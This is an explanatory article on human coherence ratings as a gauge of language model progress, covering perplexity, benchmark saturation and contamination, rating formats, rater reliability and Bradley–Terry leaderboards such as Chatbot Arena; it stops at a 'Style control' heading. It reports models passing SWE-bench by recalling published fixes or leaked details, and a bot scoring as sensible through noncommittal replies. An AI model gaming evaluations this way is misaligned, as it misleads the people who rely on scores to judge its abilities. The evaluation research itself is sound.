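# Human judgements of coherence as a measure of language model progress

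## Coherence ratings and the case for using them to track progress

A coherence rating is a person's judgement of whether a piece of writing makes sense as a whole. Researchers collect these ratings for text written by language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. If raters judge each new model in the same way, their scores form a series over time. Researchers can plot this series to see how fast the models are improving, or extend it to guess when machine text will read as well as a person's. The more common measure of progress is the automated benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that a program marks against stored answers or tests.

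The idea seems to have no founding paper, but pieces of it appear in largely unrelated literatures. *Post Turing* (Tikhonov and Yamshchikov, 2023), a survey of evaluation methods, starts from Alan Turing's 1950 suggestion to ask whether a machine can imitate human conversation, since nobody can agree on what "think" means. In 2017 the speech-technology researchers Shen and colleagues had people rate machine-written sentences. Google had raters judge whether its 2020 chatbot's replies made sense. Between 2021 and 2023, forum writers and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, worked on how long a machine's text can pass as human. Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena now rank models by users' votes. Some of this work concerns coherence in the strict sense, and some a vaguer overall impression.

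### What coherence means

Consider a short invented passage:

> Mara locked the bakery at six and walked home along the river. The evening was mild, and she stopped on the bridge to watch the rowers. At half past six she was still behind the counter, serving the last of the queue. There had never been a river in the town.

A marker who graded the passage one sentence at a time would find nothing wrong. Only someone who read the sentences together would notice that they don't fit. The passage is fluent, which means its individual sentences are smooth, but it isn't coherent. Coherence is the degree to which a reader judges that the parts of a text fit each other and the context.

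*Is Incoherence Surprising?* (Beyer, Loáiciga and Schlangen, 2021) distinguishes coherent discourse from a mere collection of utterances by, among other things, the choice of expression, the logical relation between events, and an implicit fit with what people know about the world. Because of this last criterion, coherence is not entirely separate from truth. A paragraph explaining that the embassies are in Sydney because it is the capital of Australia is coherent but false, and a rater who knows that the capital is Canberra may mark it down. A text can also be incoherent even though each statement in it is true, as in "Copper conducts electricity, Lisbon lies on the Tagus, and so whales are mammals."

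Coherence ratings do not measure usefulness. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) contains a recent set of rating instructions, written for a language model acting as judge, though a person could follow them. It defines coherence as intelligibility, grammatical readability, connected ideas and a consistent train of thought. Contradictions can lower the score even when the individual claims are true, and a refusal does not count as incoherent just because it is a refusal. A well-written refusal can therefore get the top score without helping the user. The instructions also include some fluency in coherence by requiring grammatical readability, so two teams can both report "coherence" while measuring somewhat different things.

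(Writers on AI safety also use "coherence" for the consistency of an agent's goals. That is a separate subject.)

Automatic ratings would be cheaper than human ones. *CoheSentia* (2023), a collection of machine-generated texts with coherence scores from human workers, was created partly because earlier automatic measures did not fully capture coherence and could be affected by quirks of a particular task. Perplexity, the best-known automatic measure of language models, was not designed to measure coherence.

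### How a model writes, and what perplexity measures

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A thousand-word answer takes well over a thousand draws. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, adjusting it to make the tokens that people wrote more probable. Later, they adjust it towards answers that people or programs score highly.

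The input at every draw includes the earlier text, which lets a model keep Mara at home once she has gone there. But no separate step compares the third sentence with the first. Many current models write out their working before they answer, and may fix mistakes there, but the same loop produces this working.

Suppose that after the words "The kettle is", people write one of four words with the frequencies below. A model has learned which four words are possible but not how common each one is, so it gives each a probability of 1/4. The "surprise" of a word, measured in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of one over its probability, so a word with probability 1/4 has a surprise of 2 bits.

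| Next word | Frequency in human text | Model's probability | Surprise for the model | Surprise for a perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boiling | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| on | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| empty | 1/8 | 1/4 | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| broken | 1/8 | 1/4 | 2 bits | 3 bits |

Cross-entropy is the model's average surprise, weighted by how often people use each word. Here it is 2 bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to the cross-entropy, which gives 4, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower is better for both measures, but even a perfect predictor averages ½×1 + ¼×2 + ⅛×3 + ⅛×3 = 1.75 bits, a perplexity of about 3.4, because people do not always write the same thing. KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution is from the human one. It is the model's cross-entropy minus that minimum, or 0.25 bits per token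 in this example. With real text, researchers can compute the cross-entropy directly but not the KL divergence, since nobody knows the true frequencies.

Human raters are useful because perplexity has limitations, even though it is exact, takes little compute and falls steadily as models improve. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text somebody else wrote, while a reader cares about the text the model writes itself. It is also an average over every word, so it will hardly change when a passage goes wrong at only a handful of words out of about fifty, as the bakery passage does. Perplexities are also awkward to compare between models. Tikhonov and Yamshchikov call it questionable to compare them on the same text when the models split that text into different tokens, unless one corrects for the difference.

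### What goes wrong with automated benchmarks

Most claims about progress therefore rest on benchmarks. Benchmarks stop being informative when the best models reach the top of the scale (saturation), when the answers leak into training data, or when too many answers are marked incorrectly. As an example of saturation, Tikhonov and Yamshchikov describe models scoring 90% or more on several standard language tests before the end of 2022, after which researchers moved on to harder ones.

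FrontierMath Tier 4 is a current case. Epoch AI built it from research-level mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* documents the original set of 50 problems, 48 of them private. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), puts the best score at the launch in July 2025 at about 5%. A few days after the launch, Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gave 6.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini. Both scores amount to two or three problems. QbitAI also recalls a remark on Epoch's website that some of the problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades.

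AI models took fourteen months to saturate FrontierMath's hardest tier. In September 2026, OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* listed a score of 97.6% for the new model. QbitAI reported that Astra had solved the one problem no AI had yet solved, and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. Most of the improvement came late. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was still below 10% in early 2026, and its successor Fable 5 reached 88% that June.

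The early and late figures come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected twelve problems and removed seven, leaving 43. Errors in at most 19 of the original 50 problems cannot explain a rise of more than 90 points, so the progress is real. Still, it is uncomfortable that a flagship test vetted by expert mathematicians contained so many errors for most of its useful life. Epoch AI also discloses that OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to part of it.

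The obvious remedy is a harder test. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces one with 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, each requiring a proof that software can verify. Astra solved 2 of them in the benchmark run, and 5 once Epoch added further attempts with larger budgets. In the same month, therefore, Astra scored 97.6% on one mathematics test and 3% on the next. Each replacement test leaves room to measure improvement again, but its scores don't continue the earlier series, which makes a long-term trend hard to draw. Epoch AI expects solutions to leak into training data for this test too, and plans to drop problems solved before a model's training cutoff.

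Leakage and faulty marking did more damage to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real bug reports. A model's change to the code passes if it satisfies hidden tests. In the six months before OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* in February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least 59.4% of these tasks were flawed. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, such as the name of a function, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

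The 59.4% applies to tasks chosen because a model struggled with them, so it is weak evidence about the other 362. Still, it amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set. A programmer who fixed every bug correctly and failed only the tests for those tasks would score around 84%, close to where the models had stalled.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 flawed tasks that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. On one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter missing from the description, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned of the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI also tested models from three companies, including itself, and all of them could reproduce the original human fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

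OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. The best pass rate on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of those tasks were also broken and withdrew the recommendation.

Episodes like these push people towards human judgement. Reiter, in *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, calls MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, buggy, leaked and too easy, and would like to see more human evaluation. He worries more that developers neglect whatever is hard to score. In his own work on software for patients, models keep producing text that upsets its readers. The programmer and blogger Willison (2024) quoted a passage in favour of side-by-side votes by users, called "vibemarking", over benchmarks. Neither proposes coherence ratings specifically, but both, like the case for such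 ratings, reflect a suspicion that readers notice something automated scoring misses.

### Goodhart's law and three claims about human ratings

The problem is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop measuring what it was chosen for once it becomes a target. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, trace the law to Charles Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. Marilyn Strathern later gave it its general wording. Passing the SWE-bench tests was correlated with programming skill as long as skill was the main way to pass them. Once a high score was worth having, other ways of raising it, such as remembering the published fix, were just as useful, and the score could no longer be used to distinguish them from skill.

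The case for human ratings is that they are less vulnerable to this. It combines three claims that need separate tests, because any of them could be true while the others are false.

Coherence ratings have no answer key for a model to memorise. By contrast, a model could recall a published bug fix word for word, because one particular fix existed and the tests were written around it. Coherence ratings therefore seem to be protected against leakage, but not against a developer who learns what raters like and trains a model to supply it. If raters' taste is as learnable as an answer key, this advantage is weaker than it sounds.

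Raters can invent new questions for each evaluation, so the questions cannot already be in a model's training data. A benchmark has this advantage only when it is first released. But if this year's model answers different questions from last year's, part of any difference in their scores may come from the questions. A newly worded question may also cover familiar content, since people tend to ask chatbots similar things.

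Readers can notice nonsense that no test-writer foresaw, and benchmark audits offer some support for this. According to QbitAI, the few Tier 4 answers that models got right at the launch rested on correct assumptions that were not properly justified, a flaw that a mathematician reading the working could detect but the automatic check of the final answer could not. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, OpenAI had both software agents and human engineers look for tests so thin that an incomplete fix would pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. But these readers were specialists who had time and knew what they were looking for, so the audits don't show whether an ordinary rater, paid by the item or voting for fun, would catch as much.

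None of the three addresses saturation. When raters judge only whether a reply makes sense, the share that passes cannot exceed 100%, and on short everyday replies the best current models are presumably close to that already. Longer texts leave more room for improvement because they give a model more chances to contradict itself, but they take raters more hours to read.

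## Asking people whether a text makes sense

A coherence score depends heavily on what researchers ask raters to do. They have asked for a yes or no answer, a numerical rating, a choice between texts, and a mark at the exact words where a text stops making sense. A model's text can score close to human writing in one format and well below it in another, so anyone tracking scores over several years has to use the same format throughout.

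### The yes-or-no question and Google's Meena

In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) used the yes-or-no format to evaluate Meena, a Google chatbot trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversation. Paid online crowd workers judged its replies one at a time, first answering whether each reply made sense in context. They were told to use common sense and answer no if anything seemed "confusing, illogical, out of context, or factually wrong". The chatbot's sensibleness is the share of its replies judged to make sense, so coherent but false replies also lower it.

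A bot can get its replies rated sensible by keeping them noncommittal. To demonstrate this, the team built GenericBot, which answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters called 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot from Microsoft that the team considered clearly more human-like. In one sample conversation, however, raters rejected "I don't know" as an answer to what was nice about Fiji, because the bot's side had already named it as a favourite island.

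The team therefore added a second question, which asked whether a reply that made sense was also specific to the context. If somebody says they love tennis, "That's nice" is not specific, because it could follow dozens of other remarks, but a reply that mentions Roger Federer is. A reply that makes no sense counts as not specific. The Sensibleness and Specificity Average, or SSA, is the mean of the percentages of replies judged sensible and specific. None of GenericBot's replies were specific, so its SSA is (70 + 0)/2 = 35%. DialoGPT's is (62 + 39)/2, or about 51%, so it ranks above GenericBot, as the team expected.

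Averaging sensibleness and specificity lowers the score for bland replies, but a bot whose replies always made sense and were never specific would still score 50%, slightly more than DialoGPT scored in live conversation.

Google collected the judgements in two ways. In the static version, each bot replied to the same 1,477 snippets of conversation, one to three turns long, and five workers judged every reply. In the interactive version, people chatted with a bot about whatever they liked for 14 to 28 turns, with at least 100 conversations for nearly every system. For the human benchmark, company volunteers held 100 conversations with each other, and independent workers judged what they said. The interactive scores for people and for the rival bots were:

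| System | Sensible | Specific | SSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97% | 75% | 86% |
| Mitsuku | 72% | 40% | 56% |
| Cleverbot | 68% | 45% | 56% |
| DialoGPT | 57% | 39% | 48% |
| XiaoIce | 45% | 17% | 31% |

The finished Meena had an SSA of 79%, and a basic version had 72%.

Some of these comparisons are rough. XiaoIce is a Mandarin chatbot designed to keep users engaged over the long term, and most of the volunteers who tested it shared one account, which its developers said would hurt its performance. Cleverbot, judged with the same two questions in both tests, scored 44% in the static test and 56% in live chat. Adiwardana and colleagues suspect that it did better in live chat because it could steer conversations towards topics it handled well, and because greetings and goodbyes made up a good part of such short chats.

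The most important result for forecasting is that versions of Meena with lower perplexity tended to get better ratings. Adiwardana and colleagues trained many versions that differed in size, design and length of training, and compared each one's perplexity with its ratings. R², the share of the variation in ratings that a straight-line relation with perplexity accounts for, was 0.93 for static sensibleness, 0.94 for static specificity and 0.93 for interactive SSA. The best version had a perplexity of 10.2. The team suggested that lowering perplexity further might bring the human SSA of 86% within reach, but said it was unclear whether the trend would continue.

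There are two reasons to be careful with that extrapolation. Every point on the line is a version of one model trained on the same data with the same vocabulary, so the line is weak evidence about other models. And the rise from 72% to 79%, which closed half of the remaining gap to humans, came without any change to the underlying model or its perplexity. Two percentage points came from changing how the software picks among likely words, and five from a rule that discarded replies repeating an earlier turn.

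Developers seem to have largely stopped reporting sensibleness scores of this kind in their announcements, presumably because the scores saturate. Tikhonov and Yamshchikov describe a general move towards asking people which of two answers they prefer, since detailed criteria are hard to write down. Researchers still use coherence ratings to study machine-written stories and the side effects of altering a model, often with another language model as the rater.

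### Numbers and choices

A yes-or-no answer can't separate a slightly awkward text from a hopeless one. Most researchers who want that distinction use a rating scale. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) surveyed 45 papers whose raters came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The most common format was a five-point scale, used in 24 of the papers. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer's own coherence question was "How well do the sentences in the story fragment fit together?", with 1 labelled "lowest" and 5 "highest".

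The answers can be averaged into one number per model, but 19 of those 24 papers labelled only the ends of the scale, so raters had to decide for themselves what a 3 meant. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) gave its raters a description of the kind of text that belongs at different points of the scale, along with examples of stories that met or failed each criterion. This should help raters agree, but scores can still saturate on a scale that stops at 5.

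Magnitude estimation, a method from the psychology of perception, has no maximum score. The rater gets a reference text with a fixed number and a question such as "If the first text scores 100 for coherence, what would you give this one?" A text that seems twice as coherent gets 200. In principle this suits a long series of models, because a better model can always score higher. But "twice as coherent" doesn't have an obvious meaning in the way that "twice as long" does. Some raters will also spread their numbers from 10 to 1,000 while others stay between 80 and 120, so researchers have to rescale each person's answers before averaging them, which may remove real differences.

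In the remaining formats, raters don't give numbers. In best–worst choice, a rater reads four stories, for example, and picks the most and least coherent. These two choices rank five of the six possible pairs, all except the middle two stories. A text's score is the number of times raters called it best minus the number of times they called it worst, divided by the number of times they saw it. However, the rater has to keep four stories in mind, and an inattentive rater can click at random undetected. *A Temporal Variational Model for Story Generation* (2021) required raters to explain why a story was the best or the worst, and rejected 22% of them on the first run for inadequate explanations such as "bad".

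In pairwise comparison, people compare two texts at a time. *Re3* (2022) showed workers two stories written from the same premise and asked questions comparing them. People tend to find this easier than giving a number, and a formula such as the Bradley–Terry model can turn the wins and losses into one score per language model. But a win only means that one text seemed better than the other, and both may be nonsense. Comparing every pair also gets expensive quickly, since 10 models make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950. Tikhonov and Yamshchikov point out that raters without clear criteria may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no ranking can reproduce.

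The instructions that accompany the question also matter. *Re3* instructed workers to "quickly read or skim" the two stories and to expect the whole task to take about five minutes. Skimming is a reasonable way to judge overall quality, but a poor way to find out whether a story's ending contradicts its beginning.

### Marking where a text goes wrong

Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) objected in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* that comparisons can only show relative improvement, and that ratings don't show why the rater chose a score. In their alternative, SCARECROW, a rater reads a one-sentence prompt and a paragraph that continues it, without knowing whether a person or a model wrote the paragraph. The rater then highlights the smallest stretch of text that contains a problem, picks one of ten error types, rates its severity from 1 ("almost no impact on quality") to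 3 ("very difficult to understand"), and writes a short explanation.

Five of the types concern language: grammar and usage, straying from the prompt, redundancy, self-contradiction, and incoherence. Three concern facts: bad arithmetic, wrong encyclopedic knowledge, and violations of common sense. The last two, "needs Google" and "technical jargon", mark places where the reader needs outside help, and aren't strictly errors. The "incoherent" type covers only confusing text that doesn't fit the other four language types. In the ordinary sense, text is also incoherent when it contradicts itself or strays from the prompt, and arguably when it violates common sense in some ways.

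The bakery passage, in which Mara walks home along a river and then turns out to be still at work in a town without one, shows how the formats differ. Suppose that a better model writes the same passage without the last sentence, so that one of the two contradictions disappears. A careful rater might answer like this (the answers are invented):

| Format | Original passage | Without the last sentence |
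|---|---|---|
| "Does it make sense?" | No | No |
| "How well do the sentences fit together?" (1–5) | 2 | 3 |
| Marking errors | Two self-contradictions: "still behind the counter" and "never been a river" | One self-contradiction: "still behind the counter" |

The model has halved its errors, but the yes-or-no question shows no progress. The same would happen with a long story, because one error is enough for a "no" and nearly every long story contains one. The scale records an improvement, but a 3 could equally mean that the rater found the prose a little dull. Only the marked spans show what changed. A rater in a hurry, though, might answer "yes" for both versions, rate both 4 and mark no errors in either.

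Dou and colleagues collected about 13,000 annotations, with more than 41,000 marked spans, of 1,300 news paragraphs written by people and by four models up to OpenAI's GPT-3. They measured the average share of each text that readers marked with each type of error. Incoherence, common-sense errors and encyclopedic errors all became rarer as models grew. Grammar errors and straying from the prompt stopped improving at GPT-3. Self-contradiction was more common in the medium-sized or large models than in the smallest, GPT-2 Small, whose text was so often incoherent that it had little chance to contradict itself. A single coherence score would have combined the fall in incoherence with the rise in self-contradiction.

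The settings for choosing words made a surprising difference, as they had for Meena. When GPT-3 always chose the most likely next word, readers marked more errors in its text than in that of GPT-2 XL, a model with less than a hundredth of its parameters. When GPT-3 used the same rule with a penalty for repeating words, readers marked about as few errors as in human-written articles. A chart of progress drawn in 2021 could therefore have placed GPT-3 behind GPT-2 XL or level with people, depending on this one setting.

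Readers also found errors in the human-written text, and they marked more jargon and more claims in need of checking there than in any model's text. This makes human paragraphs a useful baseline for how many marks a careful reader leaves on ordinary journalism.

Annotation this detailed is expensive. Dou and colleagues paid each worker $40 to take a training course with a test. Those who scored at least 90 out of 100 then earned $3.50 per paragraph. About ten workers read each paragraph, bringing the cost to around $35 per paragraph. Karpinska and colleagues paid three workers 20 cents each for a story of similar length. Dou and colleagues also limited their method to single paragraphs of 80 to 145 tokens, because they thought longer texts would be hard for crowd workers and would need extra categories for the narrative. The method therefore does not cover contradictions between distant pages,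 which might be the most useful ones to count in current models.

### Who rates, and under what instructions

Karpinska and colleagues tested how far cheap ratings from Mechanical Turk workers can be trusted. They took 200 writing prompts from Reddit and paired each with a story by a Reddit user and stories by a version of GPT-2 trained on the same forum. They cut all the stories to at most 150 words. Three workers rated each story for grammar, coherence, likability and relevance to the prompt, and no worker took part in more than one experiment. English teachers also rated stories.

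Human-written stories received an average coherence rating of 4.11 on one day, 3.92 on another and 4.05 on a third, with identical settings. Workers with the same record on the platform but from countries where English isn't the main language gave them an average of 3.45. The stories were the same each time, so these are differences between groups of raters.

Many workers were barely reading. Amazon's records showed one worker averaging six minutes per story, but the clock runs even while a task sits open in another browser tab. The median time between that worker's submissions was 13 seconds, about a quarter of what the fastest teacher needed. When Karpinska and colleagues removed everyone with a median below 40 seconds, they lost about 42% of the ratings on average, and the second day's coherence score rose from 3.92 to 4.33. Stricter entry requirements hardly helped, probably because few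 clients on the platform ever reject work, so almost everyone has an excellent record.

The most important finding was that workers' scores reflected the difference between human and GPT-2 stories only when they could compare the two directly. Workers who saw only human stories and workers who saw only GPT-2 stories gave similar average scores, but workers who saw a human story and a GPT-2 story for the same prompt side by side rated the human one significantly higher. The teachers did distinguish the two kinds of text, though they needed longer for the GPT-2 stories and agreed less about them.

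If a new panel each year rates only that year's model, its members may adjust their standards to the texts they see, and ratings could stay flat even as models improve. Karpinska and colleagues recommend having raters judge human-written texts alongside the model's. A study spanning several years could reuse the same human texts in every round and report the gap between their ratings and the model's instead of the model's raw score.

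Other story researchers had similar problems. *STORIUM* (2020) found very low agreement among Mechanical Turk workers even on fluency, and the timings indicated that most hadn't read the context for the text they were judging. *Computational Storytelling and Emotions* (2022) cites an experiment in which workers did little better than guessing on a hidden check question. *The Next Chapter* (2023) admitted only workers who had passed a reading test and still found large disagreements. It links these to giving workers just two worked examples and no detailed training. The contrast with SCARECROW's paid course suggests that instruction matters at least as much as selection, although none of these studies varied the two separately.

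*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, reports that Mechanical Turk workers tend to judge a text's form more than its content. This bias is especially damaging when measuring coherence, because raters who focus on form will accept fluent sentences that don't fit together, and generated text has become more fluent since the survey. The survey notes that some researchers have switched to teachers or to raters trained in person for this reason. *STORIUM* relied on users of an online storytelling platform, who judged the text without pay because they wanted to use it in their own stories.

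Researchers can also filter ratings after collecting them. *Plan, Write, and Revise* (2019) collected two ratings per story on a five-point scale and discarded pairs that differed by more than two points, 11% of the total. This removes careless ratings, but it also removes stories that one attentive reader found baffling and another found clever, so the remaining scores overstate how much readers agreed.

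### Whether a model can do the judging

Some paid raters already secretly use a chatbot to do the work, according to Tikhonov and Yamshchikov. The advantages of doing this openly are that a language model doesn't get bored, costs little, and can reread model output from 2020 and 2026 in one afternoon under the same instructions, which no human panel can do. Tikhonov and Yamshchikov cite one study in which OpenAI's GPT-4 labelled the relevance of documents better than outside contractors did. They also note that, as a judge, GPT-4 favoured its own writing more than people did and seemed to be influenced by the order of the candidates.

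*Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) tests coherence more directly, using 25 pairs of short stories. Eighteen pairs came from a psychology experiment on reading, and seven were newly written with the help of Anthropic's Claude. The stories in each pair differ only in one passage in the middle. In one version of the title story, Mary is a committed vegetarian, so it makes no sense when she later orders a cheeseburger. In the other version, nothing conflicts with her order.

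De Langis and colleagues gave the stories to six openly available models and first looked for signs of the contradiction inside the models. In all six, the critical sentence had higher perplexity, meaning it was less predictable to the model, when it clashed with what came before. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to tell the two versions apart. Its accuracy was 80% to 96% at the end of the critical sentence, depending on the model, but fell to between 60% and 82% by the end of the story.

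They then asked the models directly, in one version by having them rate how coherent or consistent each story seemed on a scale from 1 to 7. Llama 3.1 70B, the best of the six, gave the coherent stories 6.47 on average and the incoherent ones 4.61. For four of the six models, the two averages differed by less than a point, and Qwen2.5 7B gave 6.63 and 6.61. Asking a plain true-or-false question didn't help, and letting a model reason in writing first didn't reliably help either. One of the two reasoning models described a character's extra workouts before and after his walks as "a bit odd", though nothing was wrong with that part of the story.

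The models' internal measures and their ratings differ strikingly, but the comparison gives the internal measures an advantage. De Langis and colleagues knew where the contradiction was and measured at that sentence, while a model giving a rating had to find it unaided. They acknowledge that the internal signal may track surprise more than incoherence, and good stories also contain many surprises. One of their three wordings for the coherence question also asked the model to rate the story's "quality", which may have made the answers a less clear measure of coherence. The human data for these stories are reading times, not ratings, so the study doesn't establish that people would have done better on the same 1-to-7 scale, and hurried crowd workers might well not have.

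The models were also small or middling by current standards, with at most 72 billion parameters, and de Langis and colleagues tested no proprietary ones. Llama 3.1 70B did far better than the 8-billion-parameter version, whose averages were 6.26 and 6.03, so the weakness may shrink with scale. It is an open question whether the much stronger models of 2026 still have it. A team can easily check a model before trusting its coherence ratings by having it rate pairs of stories with and without a planted contradiction and seeing whether the scores differ. The same test would be worth running on the human raters.

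## Combining judgements into a score for each model

Researchers collect thousands of separate judgements, from people or machines, and must combine them into one score per model to chart progress. They can do this in several ways, and the choice of method alone can make progress look faster or slower.

### Votes, averages and strict raters

When five people answer yes or no about the same reply, as they did for Google's Meena, the simplest rule is a majority vote, which counts the reply as sensible if at least three of them say so. This stops one careless rater from deciding the result on their own, but it treats a 3–2 split like a unanimous verdict. It also makes scores saturate sooner. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of accepting any given reply, a majority of five accepts about 68% of the replies. At 70% it accepts 84%, and at 90% it accepts 99%, so a model would look almost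 perfect even if raters still rejected its replies one time in ten.

Averaging yes-or-no answers shows how divided the raters were, since the mean is the share who said yes. With ratings from 1 to 5, however, the mean treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, although raters may be far more reluctant to move from 4 to 5. A mean also depends on who rated each text. If a strict rater reads most of one model's stories and a lenient rater reads most of another's, the second model will score higher even if the stories are equally coherent.

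Exam boards have the same problem with strict and lenient markers. One solution, the many-facet Rasch model, estimates each rater's severity along with the quality of the texts. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to ratings of summaries on a five-point scale:

log [P(score c + 1) / P(score c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τc

Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the rater's severity, δ is how hard it is to score well on the aspect in question, and τc is how hard it is to get from score c to the next one up. Software finds the values that best fit all the ratings at once. Suppose one rater is equally likely to give a summary a 3 or a 4. When choosing between those two scores, a rater who is one unit stricter will pick the 4 about 27% of the time.

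The method needs some overlap between raters' batches, because otherwise it can't separate a rater's strictness from the quality of the texts they read. *Rating the Raters* (2026) also recommends treating a poor fit as information about the raters, the items or the concept, instead of adjusting the formula until it fits. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that common versions of the method assume a rater's severity doesn't depend on the order in which they rate. That assumption is especially doubtful in a series that runs for years.

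### The Bradley–Terry formula

Pairwise comparisons avoid part of this problem, because a strict rater and a lenient one can still agree on which of two texts is better. To turn their choices into scores, leaderboards commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives every model a strength θ:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(θA − θB)))

The chance that one model beats another depends only on the difference between their strengths, so two equally strong models each win half the time. Multiplying the strengths by 400/ln 10, or about 174, converts them to the Elo scale used in chess.

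| Lead in Elo points | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Suppose that three models meet in 100 votes per pair (the votes are invented):

| Pair | Votes | Win rate for the first model, according to the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60–40 | 62% |
| B against C | 60–40 | 62% |
| A against C | 75–25 | 73% |

The software finds the strengths that make these votes most probable. With those strengths, each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number, which is 135 for A, 100 for B and 65 for C. A scores 86 points above B, and B scores 86 points above C. No set of scores can reproduce all three results exactly, because scores that gave A a 60% win rate over B, and B a 60% win rate over C, would give A a 69% win rate over C, not 75%.

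If A and C had never been compared directly, their results against B would still put A about 141 points ahead of C. A leaderboard can therefore compare models that were never online at the same time. Adding 1,000 points to every score would not change any of the predictions, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

*Reliable, Reproducible, and Really Fast Leaderboards with Evalica* (2024) describes software that also offers simpler rules, including the average win rate. That rate depends on which opponents a model faced, while Bradley–Terry takes their strength into account. Chess federations update Elo ratings as new results come in, which suits players whose skill changes. The skill of a language model with fixed weights stays the same, so a leaderboard can calculate scores from all its votes at once.

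*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds that the formula fits votes from Chatbot Arena less well when the two models are related. The mismatch is largest between versions of the same model, smaller between different sizes, and smallest between models that only come from the same company. The formula is therefore least reliable for comparing a new version with its predecessor, which people interested in progress often want to do.

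Chance also limits the precision of the scores. After 1,000 votes in a nearly even match, the standard error of the win rate is √(0.25/1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. Near 50%, one Elo point changes the expected win rate by only 0.14 percentage points, so the standard error of one model's lead over the other is about 11 Elo points. The 95% interval extends about 22 points in either direction, and halving its width takes four times as many votes. A 10-point lead after 1,000 votes is therefore weak evidence that the leading model is better.

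### How Chatbot Arena produces its scores

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, applies this formula to votes from the public. A visitor types a prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models side by side. In the period that *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) covers, the visitor could choose either answer, call it a tie, or say that both were bad. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names only after the vote and doesn't count votes cast once the names are shown.

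Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires every battle to include at least one publicly available model, and at least 20% of battles to be between public models only. Public models have equal chances of appearing, with some adjustments, whereas an earlier version of LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* gave more battles to models with high or uncertain scores. A model needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before Arena lists it. If the votes date from before the model's public release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

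According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site discards about 10% of votes because they come from prompts that many people have submitted, and a further few per cent because the user tried to make a model reveal its identity. It then gives less weight to common kinds of battle, so that heavily sampled models don't dominate the fit. Since May 2026 Arena has also counted votes from ordinary chats, which it converts into battles between two random models. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term to the formula for each bias.

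Ties are awkward to score because the basic formula only allows for wins and losses. In the votes from 2023 and 2024 that Chen and colleagues examined, 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were judgements that both answers were bad, so over a third had no winner. Their analysis counts each of these votes as half a win for both models. This keeps the votes in the calculation, but two excellent answers then have the same effect on the scores as two nonsensical ones. Measuring whether models have become coherent, rather than which one is ahead, requires telling these cases apart.

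Each published score has a confidence interval, and Arena also reports a "rank spread", the range of ranks that the intervals allow. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the site's open-source ranking software, gives an example with ten models, in which OpenAI's o3 is fourth with 1,079 points and an interval from 1,073 to 1,086. By Arena's rule, o3 could rank anywhere from second to ninth.

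### Style control

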